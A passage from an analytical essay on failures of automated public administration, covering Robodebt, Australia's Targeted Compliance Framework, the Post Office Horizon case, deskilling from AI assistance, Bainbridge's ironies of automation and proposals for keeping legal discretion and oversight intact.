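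Other checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department did not have it finalised. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised against the practice and two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court.

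The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, putting the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion across roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and later refunded it. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Tribunal losses can be very good evidence about a method, even though they are poor evidence of how common mistakes are. If a tribunal member finds that averages cannot prove debts, the reasoning applies to every debt that rests on an average, whereas a finding that an official misread a payslip has little bearing on anyone else's case. An agency should therefore sort its losses by the reason for them, and have someone independent decide whether to suspend a disputed method while lawyers settle the legal question.

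Unlike with the Targeted Compliance Framework, some officials understood the fault in Robodebt from the beginning, but those with the power to stop the scheme also depended on the savings it promised. A legal warning is more likely to work if the lawyer can send it to someone outside the programme, such as an audit committee, and if advice that finds a scheme unlawful cannot be left as a draft.

### A measure that improves when decisions get worse

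The scheme was meant to recover money people actually owed. Managers tracked the number of notices and the value of the debts, and a false debt raised both. The $5,850 bill to the shop worker would have looked like a success unless the worker overturned it.

Organisations usually introduce a throughput measure because a large office needs to know how much work it gets through. The measure becomes dangerous when a mistake counts as much as a correct decision, or more. Managers can test for this by asking how the figure would change if half the decisions were wrong. They could replace such a measure with the amount of debt still standing after staff have checked a random sample against payslips.

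Robodebt also used an existing tool for a new purpose. Matching tax and benefit records works well for finding cases to review, since a false match wastes some of an official's time. When the agency used the same match as proof of a debt, the person who received the bill bore the consequences of a false match. The data and much of the calculation were the same, so the change could look like a simple gain in efficiency.

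The same could happen to Mrs Doyle's points table. If the authority started using it to decide which existing awards to cut, each wrong deduction would take away care that someone already relied on. New uses tend to appear first in management plans, in phrases like "use existing data to" or "extend the tool to". Each new use needs its own legal advice and tests, even if the code hasn't changed.

### When the supplier knows more than the owner

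Arkansas officials could not explain the algorithm that set people's home-care hours. The UK Post Office had a similar problem with Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to its branches. According to Information Age, hundreds of subpostmasters faced prosecution over errors in the system. The Post Office insisted for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely, but in 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could do so without the subpostmaster knowing.

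Horizon kept accounts and did not decide cases, but the Post Office treated its figures as proof that money was missing. The Post Office depended on the supplier, Fujitsu, for the detailed records that could have shown otherwise. A supplier has a commercial reason to defend its product, so an organisation that can only ask the supplier whether the software works has no independent check.

An organisation's dependence on a supplier starts with the contract, often because buying a finished service is cheaper than employing specialists. One sign of dependence is that staff have to open a support ticket to find out why a person received a particular result. The organisation can ask for the decision rules, full logs, a test copy of the system and the right to show all of these to a court or auditor. It also needs at least a few people who can use them. One exercise is to have staff explain 20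 randomly chosen results without the supplier's help.

Agencies depend even more on their suppliers when they use language models, because a supplier may withdraw the version an agency has tested and offer a different one. The agency should therefore keep its own set of past cases and run the new version on them before switching. Building software in-house avoids some of these problems but does not guarantee that an organisation understands its systems. The department's own technical teams, for example, maintained the Targeted Compliance Framework.

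### Losing people and practice

Organisations lose knowledge of their systems when staff leave or move. In July 2022, three months after the law on penalties changed, the Australian government split in two the department that had drafted the amendment. The Ombudsman did not name this as a cause, but reorganisations often separate the people who remember why a system works as it does from the people who run it. A telling sign of this risk is that everyone sends difficult questions to the same person. People find it hard to write down everything they know, so before leaving, that person could watch a colleague handle several real faults.

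Staff who stay can lose skills through lack of practice. The best-known recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

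All 19 doctors were highly experienced, so the fall is striking. However, this was an observational study of 1,443 examinations, and nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without the system. The uncertainty range for the fall runs from under 2 to over 10 percentage points. The number of examinations at the centres also rose during the period, so tiredness or different patients may explain part of the fall.

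*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a related effect on learning from a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. The developers were learning a new skill in about an hour, whereas the Polish doctors were already skilled.

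The evidence closest to administrative work comes from an accounting firm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes how the firm's accountants had relied on software for years to manage clients' fixed assets. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found they could no longer do the work properly. Neither they nor their managers had noticed this loss of skill while the software was running.

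None of these studies measured contextual judgement about a person's needs, so the size of the colonoscopy effect cannot be assumed to apply to caseworkers. Doctors in the colonoscopy study were looking for something visible, and a laboratory could confirm what they found. A caseworker may never learn whether an award was right, so skill at setting awards might be weaker to begin with and its loss harder to notice. However, caseworkers who still visit people keep practising part of the job. The Arkansas nurses continued to assess people after 2016, but a nurse who joined that year would never have set anyone's hours.

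An authority could preserve and measure caseworkers' ability to decide without the software. If a caseworker handles 40 files a day, the software could hide its result on two of them until the caseworker has decided. Over a month of 20 working days, that gives 40 unaided decisions per person, and managers could have a second caseworker check some of them. This takes time. To protect applicants, the caseworker would compare their own decision with the software's result before any letter went out.

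### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why lost practice matters most when a system fails. Designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. These include watching for faults and taking over when something unusual happens. An operator who takes over needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than someone who does the job every day.

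She also noted that the first generation of supervisors can be misleadingly good, because they learned the work by doing it and still use that knowledge after it is automated. Their successors have only ever watched the system, so an organisation that judges its safeguards by the first few years may overestimate how well they will work later. The problem gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. Staff almost never have to step in, so they need more training, even though it seems less necessary.

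Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft, where an operator may have seconds to react. A benefits office usually has days, so a caseworker can look up a rule or ask a colleague. But a plant operator normally knows that an alarm has gone off, whereas officials using the Targeted Compliance Framework had no signal that they should take over.

### Discretion moves to the designers

Software moves discretion within an organisation rather than removing it. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis trace this shift in the handling of Dutch student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials dealt with people directly and interpreted the rules themselves. Later, they filled in screens that guided their decisions. In the final stage, software handled nearly all the cases, and the remaining staff mainly built the system, answered questions or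 dealt with complaints.

The lawyers, analysts and programmers who turn legislation into code then make the important choices. Whoever wrote the three-point deduction in Mrs Doyle's table decided how much a second adult counts in every household, without meeting any of them. Few designers think of themselves as exercising public power, and applicants do not know who the designers are.

When the Targeted Compliance Framework was designed in 2018, its designers had no choice about cancelling payments because the law required it. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion, but the old code kept applying the mandatory rule. The software therefore never allowed leniency, although nobody had decided that leniency was never appropriate.

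Bovens and Zouridis wanted supervision of how officials convert law into software, public access to the resulting decision rules, and hardship clauses for cases the rules do not fit. These measures would let people outside the design team challenge its choices. A hardship clause also has to be usable within the software, and in Australia the discretion granted by the word "may" was not.

### The moral crumple zone

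When a system fails, blame often goes to the last person who touched it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Elish accepts that operators in such cases can be at fault, but argues that they receive more of the responsibility than their control justifies.

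The officials in the Targeted Compliance Framework could easily have become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's faults, because they formally recorded the failures that led to cancellations. Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever had a function for exercising discretion, and the Ombudsman placed the fault with the two agencies rather than the officials.

An organisation can check for the problem before anything goes wrong by comparing each person's responsibility with what they can see and change. If a caseworker's name goes on Mrs Doyle's letter, they need to know about the deduction and be able to remove it. Otherwise the letter should carry the name of the manager who approved the table. Elish's idea covers blame but not other harms, and in Robodebt most of the harm fell on the people who received the bills.

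### Why software can make rules easier to check

The alternative to software is people, whose reasons can be even harder to inspect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to prove, because investigators can examine its target and training data and rerun it with different inputs. Investigators can't rerun a caseworker's decision in this way. When nurses set care hours in Arkansas, no record could show whether a nurse had stopped considering some people's circumstances.

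The Australian case supports this argument in one respect. Once the department knew about the fault, it could identify all 964 people, because the software had treated every case the same way. If hundreds of officials had made the cancellations, with some considering the new discretion and others forgetting it, investigators would have had to read every file and might still not have known who was affected.

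Deloitte makes a weaker argument for the software. It counts 1,326 people harmed by known IT defects over five years, calculates an error rate below 0.01 percent and compares this with 5 to 6.5 percent for manual data processing. The low figure seems to come from dividing by every monthly case, so someone on benefits for two years counts 24 times. The 1,326 people are about 0.2 percent of the average monthly caseload. The count also leaves out undetected errors and the 964 unlawful cancellations. The manual rate covers mistakes in typing and spreadsheets, which are a poor comparison for decisions to stop a person's income.

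In *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko present a programming language in which each piece of code sits beside the passage of law it implements, so that a lawyer and a programmer can read them together. They used it to write out the rules for French family benefits and found an error in the government's software. If the law changed, programmers could also trace the change to the lines of code that might need updating. Deloitte could not find this link between law and code in the Australian system.

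Translating rules into code works best when the rules lead to a calculation. A provision such as "the Secretary may cancel the payment" contains no formula to translate, so the most faithful code would stop and refer the decision to an official.
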